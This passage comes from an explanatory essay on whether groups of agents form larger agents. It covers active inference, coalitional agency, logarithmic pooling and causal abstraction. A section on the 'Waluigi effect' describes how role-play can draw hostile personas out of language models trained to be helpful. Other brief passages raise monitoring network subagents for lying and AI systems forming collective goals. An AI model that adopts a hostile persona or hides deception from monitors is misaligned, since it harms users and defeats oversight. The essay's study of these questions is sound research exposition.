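The pair's internal and active states then follow the same equation as each robot's did, so the pair is the same type of agent and can join a larger group. Closure therefore holds, but only for groups that meet the conditions.

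Sorting the states is also associative. If a third robot joins later, the states through which the first two interact with it move inside the boundary, and the final boundary is the same as if we had drawn it around all three at once. But a group can meet the conditions for being an agent even when part of it doesn't. For example, two defenders might have no steady state without their goalkeeper, in which case the pair isn't an agent although the trio is.

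De Vries uses the football team as an illustration and doesn't derive the conditions for it. The second condition looks doubtful, since players may signal to each other about as quickly as they think. The third condition is hard to apply to a match, which starts, finishes and has a changing score, although Waade and colleagues note that newer versions of the theory don't require a steady state.

Kulveit finds this framework promising, probably because it is meant to provide the same type of agent, with beliefs and goals, at every level. It also gives the group some influence over its members, as when a body limits what its cells can do. A group and its members can each include the other in their generative models, so a company's wish for loyal employees could in principle be one of its predictions.

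### A pair looking for food

Researchers have mostly used simulations to study whether groups of such agents actually behave like larger agents. In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) put two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Neither was given its position. Each had a chemical sensor that gave a yes or no signal, but one agent's sensor was very good and the other's was very poor. Each agent could stay put or move one cell at a time, and could observe its partner's distance and most recent move. Each had the goal of reaching either of two targets, one private and one shared with its partner.

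The simulation compared the four combinations of two abilities, with 180 runs per combination. *Theory of mind* let the weak agent use its partner's movements as evidence about where both of them were. *Goal alignment* made both agents ignore their private targets.

Theory of mind helped the weak agent find a target sooner but did not seem to help the group. Goal alignment helped the group, although the weak agent was slower with goal alignment alone than with theory of mind alone. The group did best when the agents had both. In one run with both, the strong agent worked out its position after 25 to 50 steps. The weak agent wandered until about step 150, when it made sense of its partner's movements and headed for the shared target.

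This result comes partly from how Kaufmann and colleagues measured success. The group's free energy was low when the agents' positions clustered around the food they shared, so making both agents disregard their private targets was almost bound to lower it. The "group" was a collection of many copies of the pair, each in a separate world, and it had no sensory or active states. A whole run of the simulation counted as one step of inference by the group. Kaufmann and colleagues sketch a fuller model in which the group would sense and act on its own environment at a slower pace, but the group they simulated couldn't have been a member of a larger group.

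### A network that infers exactly

Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, found a case where one can prove what the group is doing. Each agent is either up or down and sees only its neighbours. It assumes that their states are all clues to one hidden state, which is also up or down. If Δ is the number of neighbours who are up minus the number who are down, the agent believes that the hidden state is up with probability

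1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γΔ))).

Here γ is how much the agent trusts its neighbours and ζ is its initial leaning towards up. The agent then goes up with that same probability. For example, an agent with no initial leaning and a trust of 0.5 goes up 88 per cent of the time if three of its four neighbours are up, and half the time if they are evenly split.

Physicists use the same rule to simulate a *spin glass*, a model of a magnet made of many small parts that each point up or down. If the agents take turns, the probability that the network is in a given arrangement depends only on that arrangement's energy. When trust is positive, arrangements in which neighbours agree have lower energy and occur more often.

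The network can also perform inference. Suppose three agents stand in a row, with a trust of 0.5 and no initial leanings, and we keep the first one up. The second is then up 73 per cent of the time and the third 61 per cent, although the third never sees the first. Bayes' rule gives exactly these probabilities when we apply it to the whole network's model, given that the first agent is up. Computer scientists call a network used in this way a *Boltzmann machine*.

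The match holds only under certain conditions. Two agents must trust each other equally, which is unusual among people, since a pupil may trust a teacher far more than the teacher trusts the pupil. The agents must also take turns. With a trust of 0.5, two agents who take turns agree 73 per cent of the time. If they move simultaneously, each responds to a state that the other is just leaving, and they agree only half the time. The match also depends on what each agent assumes about the world, and can fail if, for instance, an agent assumes that each neighbour reflects a separate hidden state.

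Even when everything works, the network is a different type of agent from its members. They choose actions, whereas the network only estimates hidden states, so Heins and colleagues call it a passive agent. They note that this conflicts with the claim that systems consist of active-inference agents at every level. Ramstead and colleagues had similarly claimed that Markov blankets repeat at every level from cells to societies. The counterexample shows that putting active-inference agents together isn't enough to produce another active-inference agent, though a single case doesn't show that such nesting is rare.

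### Finding the group's own model

In the spin-glass case, the group's model followed from the mathematics. For most groups, nobody knows what the model is, or whether there is one. Waade and colleagues borrowed a method that psychologists use to estimate what a person believes and wants from their choices in an experiment. They applied it to a simulated group playing a slot-machine game with three arms, each of which paid out with some probability, and estimated which generative model best explained the group's choices.

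Even in this simple game, the group's model had no straightforward relation to its members' models, so we can't safely assume that a group of cautious agents will be a cautious group. But Waade and colleagues built the group with a fixed blanket and fitted the same kind of model to it as to its members. Their method therefore assumes that both levels contain agents of this type, and shows how beliefs and preferences change between them. Browning and Chiappori's test was stricter, because it could reject the assumption that the group acts as a single consumer.

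A simulation of fish comes closer to that. Golden shiners prefer dim water, and schools of them can follow moving patches of shade although individual fish can't tell in which direction the water gets darker. In *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, Heins (2026) used a standard model in which fish speed up in the light, slow down in the dark, and try to stay close to their neighbours and swim in the same direction. Heins asked whether the school performs inference even though the individual fish in the model do not.

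If two fish swim at different speeds, the difference is evidence about how darkness changes along the line between them:

vᵢ − vⱼ ≈ κ θ · (xᵢ − xⱼ).

The v's are the fish's speeds, the x's are their positions, θ is the direction in which the water darkens and how steeply it does so, and κ is a negative number for how strongly darkness slows a fish. Comparing two fish gives evidence only about changes along the line between them, so detecting changes at right angles to it takes a third fish off that line. Heins combined this evidence from across the school into one estimate, which he interprets as the school's belief about where the shade is.

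He scored how well these estimates matched the true direction, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The score was 0.97 for schools of 64 fish and 0.54 for schools of 256, which are so spread out that the direction varies from one part to another. Shuffling the speeds among nearby fish reduced the accuracy to almost nothing, so the information was in the pattern of speeds. But the stated uncertainty was too low for big schools. At 128 fish, the squared errors averaged about three times what it implied.

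Heins lists results that would count against his account, including errors in direction and a failure to predict how the school moves when conditions change. He calculated the belief from the speeds, as any outside observer with the same data could. The most important test, which has not yet been done, is whether the belief belongs to the school. That would require finding physical features of the school that encode the belief and change as the inference requires.

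Neither the spin-glass network nor the fish school has the same type of agent at the level of the members and the level of the group, though both cases connect the two levels with some precision. The network's members are active-inference agents but the network as a whole is not, while the school as a whole may be an active-inference agent although the individual fish are not.

### Whose boundary is it?

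Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that supporters of the free-energy principle use "Markov blanket" in two senses. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term for a feature of statistical models. In a diagram of which variables influence which, a variable's blanket consists of the other variables needed to predict it as well as possible, so the blanket depends on which variables the modeller included. Friston's followers also treat blankets as real boundaries, such as a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the mathematics of the first sense doesn't justify the second.

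Whether a group has a Markov blanket can depend on what the model includes. In a model of a bakery that contains only orders, deliveries and what happens in the kitchen, the orders and deliveries form a blanket around the kitchen. If we add the baker's evening chats with a rival to the model, the orders and deliveries no longer form a blanket, even though the bakery hasn't changed. Waade and colleagues accept that the separation between a system and its surroundings is statistical and need not be causal.

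A supporter can reply that Dennett's intentional stance also depends on how we choose to describe a system, and some descriptions predict much better than others. This seems right, but it means that the evidence of agency comes from successful prediction rather than from the Markov blanket. The problem is smaller for a robot, because an engineer decides what counts as its sensors and beliefs.

A related worry is that almost anything may qualify as an agent. Many things keep a stable boundary, including stones and candle flames. The first of de Vries's conditions for a group excludes hardly any group of people, since people can't read each other's minds and interact only through speech, sight and touch. Even the shoppers in a shopping centre meet it. In 2018 Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues accepted that even two pendulum clocks that fall into step perform "mere" active inference. They reserved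 "adaptive" active inference for systems that can work out the consequences of their actions and choose between them.

That distinction resolves the worry about clocks, but it also sets a higher standard for groups, since a group could meet all of de Vries's conditions without comparing two plans. He argues that large nested agents will tend to explore because the noise inside them averages out, leaving only uncertainty about the world, which they can act to reduce. This shows how planning might arise in a group, but he offers no simulation in which it does.

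### Conflict inside an agent

Richard Ngo objects that active inference leaves no room for goals within one agent to bargain or compete. An agent has one generative model and one free energy to minimise. If it has two goals, they appear as two peaks in one distribution, like the private and shared targets on Kaufmann and colleagues' ring. Those targets couldn't strike a deal or threaten each other. Alice and Bob needed weights, promises and source code to put a shared goal ahead of their own, but the agents on the ring gave up their private targets because the researchers changed a number from 0 to 1. Kaufmann and colleagues themselves call this step a leap of faith.

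The theory is strongest when the members of a group have no conflicting interests. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* describes earlier work in which agents organise themselves into a target pattern, provided they all share one generative model. The state with the lowest free energy for the group is then also the best for every member. The assumption of a shared model fits cells in a developing body better than it fits a firm and its staff.

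One reply is to model each competing goal as an agent with its own generative model. Such agents can guess each other's plans, and researchers have used active inference to study the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other. But when we redraw the boundary around all the agents, their conflict becomes part of the group's internal states, and we have to specify what the group wants.

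Active inference can assign a group a preference that contradicts one all its members share. Waade and colleagues explain that the states an agent prefers are generally the ones its behaviour keeps returning to. A couple might quarrel every evening although both would rather have peace. If quarrelling is their steady state, the couple, considered as one agent, expects to quarrel and, in the theory's sense, prefers it. This violates the Pareto condition, and none of the conditions for merging rules it out. Describing the couple this way may help a neighbour predict whether tonight will be noisy, but it leaves out the preference for peace that both partners share.

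## Agents as probability distributions combined by logarithmic pooling

Ngo objected that active inference doesn't allow for bargaining between goals, and in 2025 he published an alternative theory called *coalitional agency*. In this theory, the members of a composite agent negotiate over how they will make decisions together, rather than merging their beliefs and goals by a formula. They accept only incentive-compatible procedures, under which nobody gains by lying.

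### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo suggests a different procedure for each kind of question, with a prediction market to settle what the group believes. Suppose Alice and Bob run a market stall and can trade tickets that pay £1 if it rains. Alice still thinks the chance of rain is 90 per cent, so she will buy at any price below 90p, while Bob, who thinks it is 10 per cent, will sell at any price above 10p. Both become less eager as they put more money at risk, and the price at which they stop trading serves as the group's probability. Anyone who trades against their own beliefs expects to lose money.

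An auction is one way to choose between plans. Suppose two departments of a company both want to use a workshop next week, and it is worth £500 to one and £300 to the other. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so if each department bids what the workshop is worth to it, the first gets it for £300. Neither can gain by bidding differently, because a higher bid can only change the result by making the department win at more than the workshop is worth to it, and a lower bid can only change it by making the department lose the workshop at a price worth paying.

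The group decides what it values by voting, and this is the step where it is hardest to keep members honest. When there are two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. With three or more, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that ensuring honesty requires a dictator, a lottery or members with similar enough values.

Procedures that each encourage honest reporting may also stop doing so when combined. Suppose the stall will sell umbrellas if the market price implies a chance of rain above 50 per cent, and ice cream otherwise. If Bob would earn £100 more from ice cream, he has good reason to push the price below 50p, even if he expects to lose £10 on the tickets.

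Ngo conceded that a procedure like I-cut-you-choose has no beliefs or goals of its own. He conjectures that a group regains them when its members bargain over how to make a wide range of decisions, because they will then want separate procedures for facts, plans and values. The prices in a market on facts would function as the group's beliefs, and the results of votes on values would function as its goals. Nobody has proved this, and Ngo called coalitional agency an interesting philosophical hypothesis that needs much more mathematical structure to become a meaningful theory.

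One reader doubted that such a coalition would last. A utility maximiser has a reason to keep its goals fixed, because a future version with different goals would serve its present goals less well. A coalition's goals, however, can change whenever power shifts between its members. The reader pointed out that the coalition's choices violate the independence axiom, and that the members might pick a leader at random, which would make the group an ordinary utility maximiser.

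Ngo answered that picking a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier. This depends on the members' preferences. A random leader would leave Alice and Bob worse off if they valued each further slice of cake less than the last, but not if they valued every slice equally. Ngo conceded that coalitions are unstable, just as countries often fall into dictatorship, but added that countries that do so tend to be overtaken by countries that don't. Such competition between groups gives some reason to expect coalitions to be common in the long run, but not to expect any particular coalition to survive.

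Members may also not always need protection from each other's lies. Two companies do, but the parts of a single mind may have been shaped together and have no chance to mislead each other. In that case, requiring incentive-compatible procedures would rule out better arrangements without any benefit. A critic who replied to one of Ngo's talks understood him to be redefining an agent as a set of cooperating subagents, on the ground that an agent needs subagents to be robust in hard domains, where it has to invent new concepts. Even if successful agents do need subagents, we could still define agency by beliefs and goals and treat subagents as a common way of achieving it.

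### Two ways to average

Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Ngo have since developed a simpler model with exact theorems, in which the members don't bargain. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, an agent is a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes, each with a nonzero probability. As in active inference, the distribution represents both what the agent expects and what it wants.

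Suppose Alice and Bob share their dinners. Left to herself, Alice has pasta on 69.9 per cent of evenings, curry on 30 per cent and fish on 0.1 per cent. Bob has pasta just as often, but for him fish is the second choice and curry the rarity. The most obvious way to combine them is a *linear pool*, which averages their probabilities. A *logarithmic pool* multiplies them instead:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ ÷ Z.

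P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the two members' probabilities for outcome o, the weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, and Z is the number that makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights, we take the square root of the product of the two probabilities for each dish and then rescale.

| | Curry | Fish | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.699 |
| Bob | 0.001 | 0.300 | 0.699 |
| Linear pool | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.699 |
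| Logarithmic pool | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.953 |

The linear pool works like random dictatorship, as if Alice and Bob tossed a coin each evening and the winner chose dinner according to their own probabilities. Under the logarithmic pool, a member who gives an option a very low probability comes close to vetoing it. If Alice gave fish a probability of zero, its pooled probability would also be zero, however much Bob liked it.

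The logarithmic and linear pools are each the closest distribution to their members by a different version of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one distribution fits another. The logarithmic pool's version penalises the group for doing things a member almost never does, while the linear pool's version penalises it for neglecting things a member often does.

The logarithmic pool is also related to Harsanyi's weighted sum. Lee, Kondor and Ngo define an agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Taking the weighted sum of the members' utilities, then exponentiating and rescaling to get probabilities, gives the logarithmic pool. They chose logarithms because of how developers train language models. A language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, and developers train it to make the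 log-probability of the training text as high as possible. Many neural networks also add up scores from several components before turning the total into probabilities, which is the same operation as logarithmic pooling.

Pooling two distributions always gives another distribution, which can itself be pooled, so the rule is closed. This meets Jan Kulveit's first requirement, that objects at every level have the same type. A distribution also fits his third requirement better than a contract does, because the distribution is supposed to represent beliefs and goals.

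### When both members gain

A group could pool its distributions and leave everybody worse off, so Lee, Kondor and Ngo add a condition. They compare how well a member does, by its own utilities, under the pool and alone. The difference is the member's *welfare gap*:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

The first term is member i's average utility when outcomes follow the pool P, and the second is its average utility when they follow the member's own distribution Pᵢ. The group is *unanimously compositional* if no member's gap is negative, and strictly so if every gap is positive.

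Alice's utilities are −0.36 for pasta, −1.20 for curry and −6.91 for fish. Her average utility is −0.618 alone and −0.533 in the pool, a gain of about 0.086, and by symmetry Bob gains the same. Curry falls from 30 per cent of dinners to 2.4 per cent and pasta takes its place, which raises Alice's average by 0.234 because she prefers pasta. Fish rises from 0.1 per cent to 2.4 per cent, which lowers her average by 0.148.

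The result depends on how much the members dislike each other's second choices. Suppose each gives the unpopular dish a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, and pasta 0.69 instead of 0.699. Each unpopular dish then takes 6.9 per cent of the dinners. For Alice, the extra fish now subtracts 0.248 and the switch from curry to pasta adds only 0.193, so she loses about 0.055, as does Bob. Members who more strongly dislike each other's second choices can therefore gain more from combining, provided that they share a favourite.

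The welfare gap can also be written as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H is *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the original example, Alice's gap is 0.6184 − 0.2230 − 0.3097 = 0.0857. The divergence is never negative, so a member can gain only if the pool is more concentrated than the member's own distribution, and by enough to make up for the mismatch between them.

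This is why linear pooling never helps everyone. Averaging different distributions always gives a result more spread out than its members are on average. The weighted average of the members' gaps must therefore be negative, so at least one member loses. Alice and Bob each lose about 0.85 under the linear pool, because half the time the other person picks dinner and often picks the dish they can't stand.

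Unanimous gain is also impossible when there are only two outcomes, even with logarithmic pooling. If xᵢ is member i's probability for the first outcome and x is the pool's, the gap is

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ ÷ (1 − xᵢ)).

When the only options are curry and pasta, a member gains only if the pool gives the member's favourite a higher probability than the member does. The pooled probability of curry always lies between the members' lowest and highest probabilities. If Alice has curry 60 per cent of the time and Bob 90 per cent, the pooled probability is 79 per cent, so Alice gains 0.08 and Bob loses 0.25. If Alice has curry 30 per cent of the time and Bob 80 per cent, they favour different dishes. The pooled probability of curry is then 57 per cent, and both lose.

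The same reasoning applies to a group of any size. Whether the pool favours curry or pasta, the member who favours that dish most strongly has to lose. With a third outcome, no member has to lose, because members can disagree about their second choices while becoming more certain of getting their shared first choice.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that strictly unanimous groups exist for any number of members and any weights, as long as no member has all the weight. In their construction, which extends the dinner example to more people, each member gives most of its probability to the same main outcome, a little to a private preference of its own, and almost none to any other member's private preference.

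The impossibility for two outcomes comes from the choice of utility function, not from pooling itself. Suppose Alice has curry 90 per cent of the time out of habit but would prefer pasta, while Bob has pasta 90 per cent of the time but would prefer curry. The pool splits dinners evenly, so both gain even with only two dishes, because each gets the preferred dish half the time instead of one time in ten. The paper's general definitions allow a member's wishes to differ from its distribution, and the existence proof uses a similar cycle of members who each nearly always produce something they don't want. The later theorems exclude such cases by deriving utility from probability.

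### Members who can never combine

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that for some sets of agents, no choice of positive weights lets every member gain. Their example has as many members as outcomes, and each member heavily favours a different outcome.

Suppose three people each eat a different favourite dish 98 per cent of the time and split the other 2 per cent equally between the other two dishes. Each person is indifferent between the dishes that aren't their favourite, so they gain from a pool only if it serves their favourite more than 98 per cent of the time. No pool can do this for all three dishes at once. Even someone with 80 per cent of the weight loses, because the pool serves their favourite only about 93 per cent of the time.

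A looser version of the problem arises when the pool is uniform, with every outcome equally likely. No member can gain from such a pool, and every member loses unless its own distribution is also uniform. In the limiting case, a member with no preferences gives every outcome the same utility, so no pool can benefit or harm it.

However, if a pool can be divided into members who all strictly gain, so can every pool close enough to it, so strict unanimity doesn't depend on exact coincidences. To prove this, Lee, Kondor and Ngo adjust every member in the same proportions as the pool. If curry is 5 per cent more likely in the new pool, each member's probability of curry also rises by 5 per cent before rescaling. The adjusted members then combine into the new pool, and if the change is small enough, they all still gain.

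### Splitting a member

Replacing a member with its parts leaves the pool unchanged if the parts combine into that member and divide its weight among themselves. Suppose Alice has a weight of one-half and consists of two parts with equal influence. Her distribution is proportional to the square root of the product of theirs. The larger pool raises her distribution to the power of one-half, which gives each part an exponent of one-quarter, the same as if it had entered the pool directly with a weight of one-quarter. Constants such as Z affect every outcome equally and disappear in the rescaling. Like Harsanyi's method, logarithmic pooling is therefore associative if everyone keeps track of the weights.

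We can split any agent in this way into as many different parts as we like, and even choose some of the parts in advance. Suppose Carol's probabilities for curry, fish and pasta are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and we insist that half of her is a fish enthusiast with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. To find the other half, we square Carol's probabilities, divide by the enthusiast's and rescale. This gives probabilities of about 0.199, 0.003 and 0.798. The other half's low probability for fish almost cancels out the enthusiast's high one, and the two halves combine exactly into Carol.

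This flexibility supports Kulveit's demand for a theory that works at every level, but it also makes decompositions easy to invent. Carol's dinners fit a pair that includes a hidden fish enthusiast as well as they fit endless other pairs, so we can't identify her real parts from her behaviour alone. The unanimity condition rules out some of these pairs. In the pair with the fish enthusiast, both members lose by combining, so they don't form a unanimously compositional group.

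That condition can fail when a member is split into parts, because the member can gain from joining a group while its parts lose. In the original dinner example, Alice gained 0.086. Suppose she consists of two equally weighted parts.

| | Curry | Fish | Pasta | Gain or loss in the pool with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's curry-loving part | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −2.03 |
| Alice's pasta-loving part | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.980 | −0.21 |
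| Alice as a whole | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0.699 | +0.086 |

The curry-loving part loses because it now hardly ever gets curry. The pasta-loving part also loses, because it was already nearly certain of pasta and now faces more fish. The pooled dinners are the same whether we describe the group as two members or three, but only the group of two is strictly unanimous. Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that one can always make a strictly unanimous group lose its strict unanimity by splitting a member so that one part gives some outcome an extremely low probability.

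Splitting a member into parts that resemble it is safer. Identical copies gain exactly as much as the member did, and if the member strictly gains, so do parts that differ from it only slightly. However, splitting a single agent into near-copies cannot create a strictly unanimous group from scratch, because members must differ substantially for all of them to gain. To a first approximation, the gains and losses of near-copies average out to zero, so in general some part loses.

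So the answer to the closure question depends on what we count as an agent. Combining distributions always produces another distribution, however we group them. But if we count the result as a composite agent only when all its members benefit, whether it qualifies depends on which members we list. Lee, Kondor and Ngo leave open when an agent can be split further with every member still benefiting.

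### Luigi and Waluigi

The theory's main application is to language models. Some users have found that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite behaviour, for example through role-play. They call this the *Waluigi effect*, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo represent a model as a logarithmic pool of personas, including a benevolent "Luigi". If Luigi's weight rises but the model's overall behaviour has to stay almost the same, as it might when developers limit how much a round of training can change the model, something has to offset Luigi's extra influence. Suppose Luigi pushes behaviour one unit in the helpful direction, a hostile persona, "Waluigi", pushes it one unit the other way, and a neutral persona has no effect. Behaviour then stays the same if Luigi's and Waluigi's weights each rise by 0.1 and the neutral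 persona's falls by 0.2.

Other personas can also offset Luigi's added weight. For example, a mildly helpful persona that pushes half a unit could lose 0.2 in weight while the neutral persona gains 0.1. The theorem allows for this because its minimum for the added weight on opposing personas shrinks when helpful personas lose weight. The paper also presents a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposing persona and none of the others loses weight. This can't occur when behaviour stays nearly fixed, because the weights must add up to 1, so Waluigi's weight has to fall if Luigi's rises and no other persona's falls. The result therefore requires some other persona, such as the neutral one, to lose weight.

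A second theorem compares two ways of making bad outcomes less likely. To a first approximation, and under the same small limit on how much the model may change, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Lee, Kondor and Ngo describe their analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have identified the mechanism in any particular model, so the result is not a tested method for developers. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" name components of a probability distribution, which need not correspond to circuits or recognisable characters.

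Ngo eventually hopes to search inside neural networks for the patterns of interaction that a good theory of subagents predicts, map the behaviour associated with each subagent, and monitor the subagents for signs of lying. One reader expected today's networks to be "kludgy messes" without this kind of structure. Another replied that if powerful agents do converge on such a structure, traces of it should already be visible in current models. Since any distribution can be split in endless ways, the evidence would have to come from inside the network, not just from the text it produces.

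### Is Alice really better off?

All these gains and losses depend on treating log-probability as a measure of what a member wants, which has an odd result in the dinner example. Alice gained 0.086 by joining Bob, but she would have gained 0.260 by staying alone and eating pasta every night, because her utility is highest when her most likely outcome is certain. If she could choose her dinners to maximise her utility, no group could make her better off. Joining benefits her only because the theory assumes that, on her own, she will keep choosing at random from her distribution.

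A proof in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* shows the same oddity clearly by combining an agent with a sharpened copy of itself, in which likely outcomes are even more likely. Carol, for example, has pasta 60 per cent of the time, and a copy whose probabilities are proportional to the cubes of hers has it 89 per cent of the time. When the two are pooled equally, the pair has pasta 78 per cent of the time. Carol gains 0.21 and her copy loses 0.27.

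Whether this is good for Carol depends on why she doesn't always have pasta. If she likes it best every night but sometimes reaches for the wrong packet, the pool corrects some of her mistakes and she is better off. Economists use the same formula, which they call the *logit model*, to describe people who pick better options more often but not always. The dinner example also makes sense on this reading, because Alice and Bob both want pasta, tend to make different mistakes, and help to prevent each other's.

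But if Carol likes variety, a week of six or seven pasta dinners would be worse for her, although the theory counts it as an improvement. We could fix this by treating a whole week's menu as one outcome and giving varied menus a higher probability. To do so, we would have to know that she likes variety, and we can't learn that from her probabilities for a single evening.

Doubling an ordinary utility function doesn't change any choice, but doubling a utility in this theory squares the probabilities, which makes the agent more decisive. Decisiveness then measures how much someone cares. This makes it possible to compare Alice's utilities with Bob's, a problem Harsanyi's method left open, but it assumes that a person who wavers cares less than one who doesn't. But someone choosing between two job offers may waver because both matter a great deal.

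The theory also can't distinguish hoping from expecting. Someone who thinks the river has a 90 per cent chance of flooding gets a higher utility from a flood than from a dry week. In active inference, modellers avoid this by holding some expectations fixed, but here one distribution represents both hopes and expectations. The average of −log Pᵢ measures how surprising member i finds what happens, so a positive welfare gap means that the member finds life in the group less surprising than life alone.

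Training a language model raises the log-probability it assigns to text written by people, whereas the welfare gap concerns the log-probability a member assigns to text the group produces. The fact that training raises log-probability therefore doesn't show that this measure is a natural fit for language models. A model that endlessly repeated the phrase a persona rates most probable could score well on that persona's welfare, but it would predict human text very poorly.

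The measure also can't represent the cult that Kulveit described, whose members have lost some of their agency to the group. If the members come to share the group's distribution exactly, each has a welfare gap of zero, as if joining had changed nothing. Comparing the group with what the members were like before they joined might reveal the loss, but the theory describes how members influence the pool and doesn't explain how membership changes them.

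Logarithmic pooling also fails the standard that Ngo set for coalitions, because members can gain by lying. If Alice tells Bob that she has pasta 99.9 per cent of the time and the other two dishes 0.05 per cent each, under the pool they eat pasta on 98.5 per cent of evenings and fish on only 1.4 per cent. She then gains 0.165 by her true utilities, nearly twice as much as by telling the truth. This may not matter for the components of a network, which cannot misreport anything. But two companies that used logarithmic pooling to plan a merger would each have good reason to exaggerate their preferences.

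## Countries modelled as agents under different voting rules

Logarithmic pooling turns any set of members into another probability distribution, whether or not they ever act together. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) instead start from a group's behaviour and ask whether a simpler model that treats the group as a single agent can predict it. This is a stricter version of Dennett's intentional stance, because the simpler model must also predict how the group will respond when someone changes its circumstances or its members. Their main worry is that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a collective agent with goals that none of them has.

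### Causal games

A *causal game* is a diagram of variables, some of which are decisions or payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose two people choose separately between the opera and a football match. The first gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at the opera and 1 if they meet at the match, and the second gets the reverse. Neither gets anything if they go to different events. Arrows lead from both decisions to both payoffs.

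Every variable also has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. A payoff's mechanism is the table of payoffs, and a decision's mechanism is the player's policy, such as "go to the opera two times in three". Mechanisms can depend on each other in a circle, since each player's policy responds to the other's. A *solution* is a set of mechanisms that are consistent with one another. The couple's game has three solutions: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each goes to their own favourite two times in three. Game theorists call these *Nash equilibria*, because neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

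An *intervention* fixes some of the mechanisms from outside and lets the others adjust. For example, giving the couple free dinners at the stadium changes the payoff table, and their policies may change in response.

### What counts as an agent

In this framework, a decision-maker is an agent if its policy is a rational response, under some utility function, to every possible setting of the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly count a response as rational if it is a *best response*, a policy that maximises expected utility given the others' policies.

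The definition covers situations that never arise. A thermostat that flips a switch to start the heating whenever the room falls below 18 degrees behaves as if it wanted a warm room. But if an electrician connected the switch to a cooler, the thermostat would keep flipping it in cold weather, while a person who wanted to be warm would stop. The thermostat is therefore not an agent whose utility depends on warmth.

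Even a stone is an agent under a utility function that gives every outcome the same utility, because every policy is then a best response. This description of the stone never makes a false prediction, but only because it makes no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that would respond differently to the same observations under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This definition excludes both the stone and the thermostat.

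The non-triviality condition doesn't exclude agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. For example, a machine might switch to an arbitrary new policy whenever anyone adjusts the machine next to it. Its behaviour varies, and every policy is a best response if all outcomes are equally good, so it counts as a non-trivial agent. Calling something an agent is informative only if its utility function rules out some of the things it could have done.

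### When a simpler model is accurate

Suppose a detailed model of a bath includes a hot tap and a cold tap, while a simpler model includes only the total flow of water. The simpler model correctly predicts how long the bath takes to fill, whichever tap we turn. It can't predict the temperature, because an extra litre a minute might come from either tap.

A *causal abstraction* is a simpler model that predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed one. To check for one, we need a way to summarise the detailed variables (here, adding the two flows) and a way to translate interventions (opening the hot tap by a litre a minute becomes raising the total flow by a litre a minute). We should then get the same answer whether we intervene in the detailed model and summarise the result, or translate the intervention and run the simpler model:

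P(τ(V) | M, y) = P(V* | M*, ω(y)).

On the left, y is an intervention in the detailed model M, V stands for the detailed variables, and τ summarises them. On the right, ω translates y into an intervention in the simpler model M*, whose variables are V*. If a model has several solutions, the whole set of probability distributions must match. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω translates, and when nobody intervenes. The abstraction is *strong* if every intervention in the simpler model is the translation of some intervention in the detailed one.

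A group is a collective agent if an accurate simpler model contains one agent in its place. The definition of an agent is the same in both models, so the group is the same kind of agent as its members and can belong to a larger group. We can also chain exact abstractions. If countries accurately summarise their citizens and a trading bloc accurately summarises the countries, the bloc accurately summarises the citizens, at least for interventions that we can translate at both steps. But some groups of agents have no accurate summary of this kind, so the framework doesn't guarantee that a group of agents is itself an agent.

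### A shared goal is not enough

Two friends each go to one of two cafés without talking first. Each gets a utility of 2 if they meet at the better café, 1 if they meet at the worse one and 0 if they miss each other. Their interests are identical, so one might expect them to form a collective agent.

The equation fails if each friend simply gives a best response to the other. Meeting at the better café is a solution, but so is meeting at the worse one, because neither friend gains by going to the other café alone. A single agent choosing for both would always send them to the better café, so the simpler model has one solution where the detailed model has two.

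The friends do form a collective agent under *first-mover rationality*, in which each acts as if the other will adapt to their choice, so each goes straight to the better café. This reasoning requires accurate beliefs about who else is an agent and what that agent wants. Whether a group counts as an agent therefore depends on how its members reason as well as what they want.

### An actor and a critic

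A whole can also have a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with *actor-critic* systems, which are common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, regardless of the actual reward. The critic's utility is minus the square of its prediction error, so a high reward does not in itself raise that utility.

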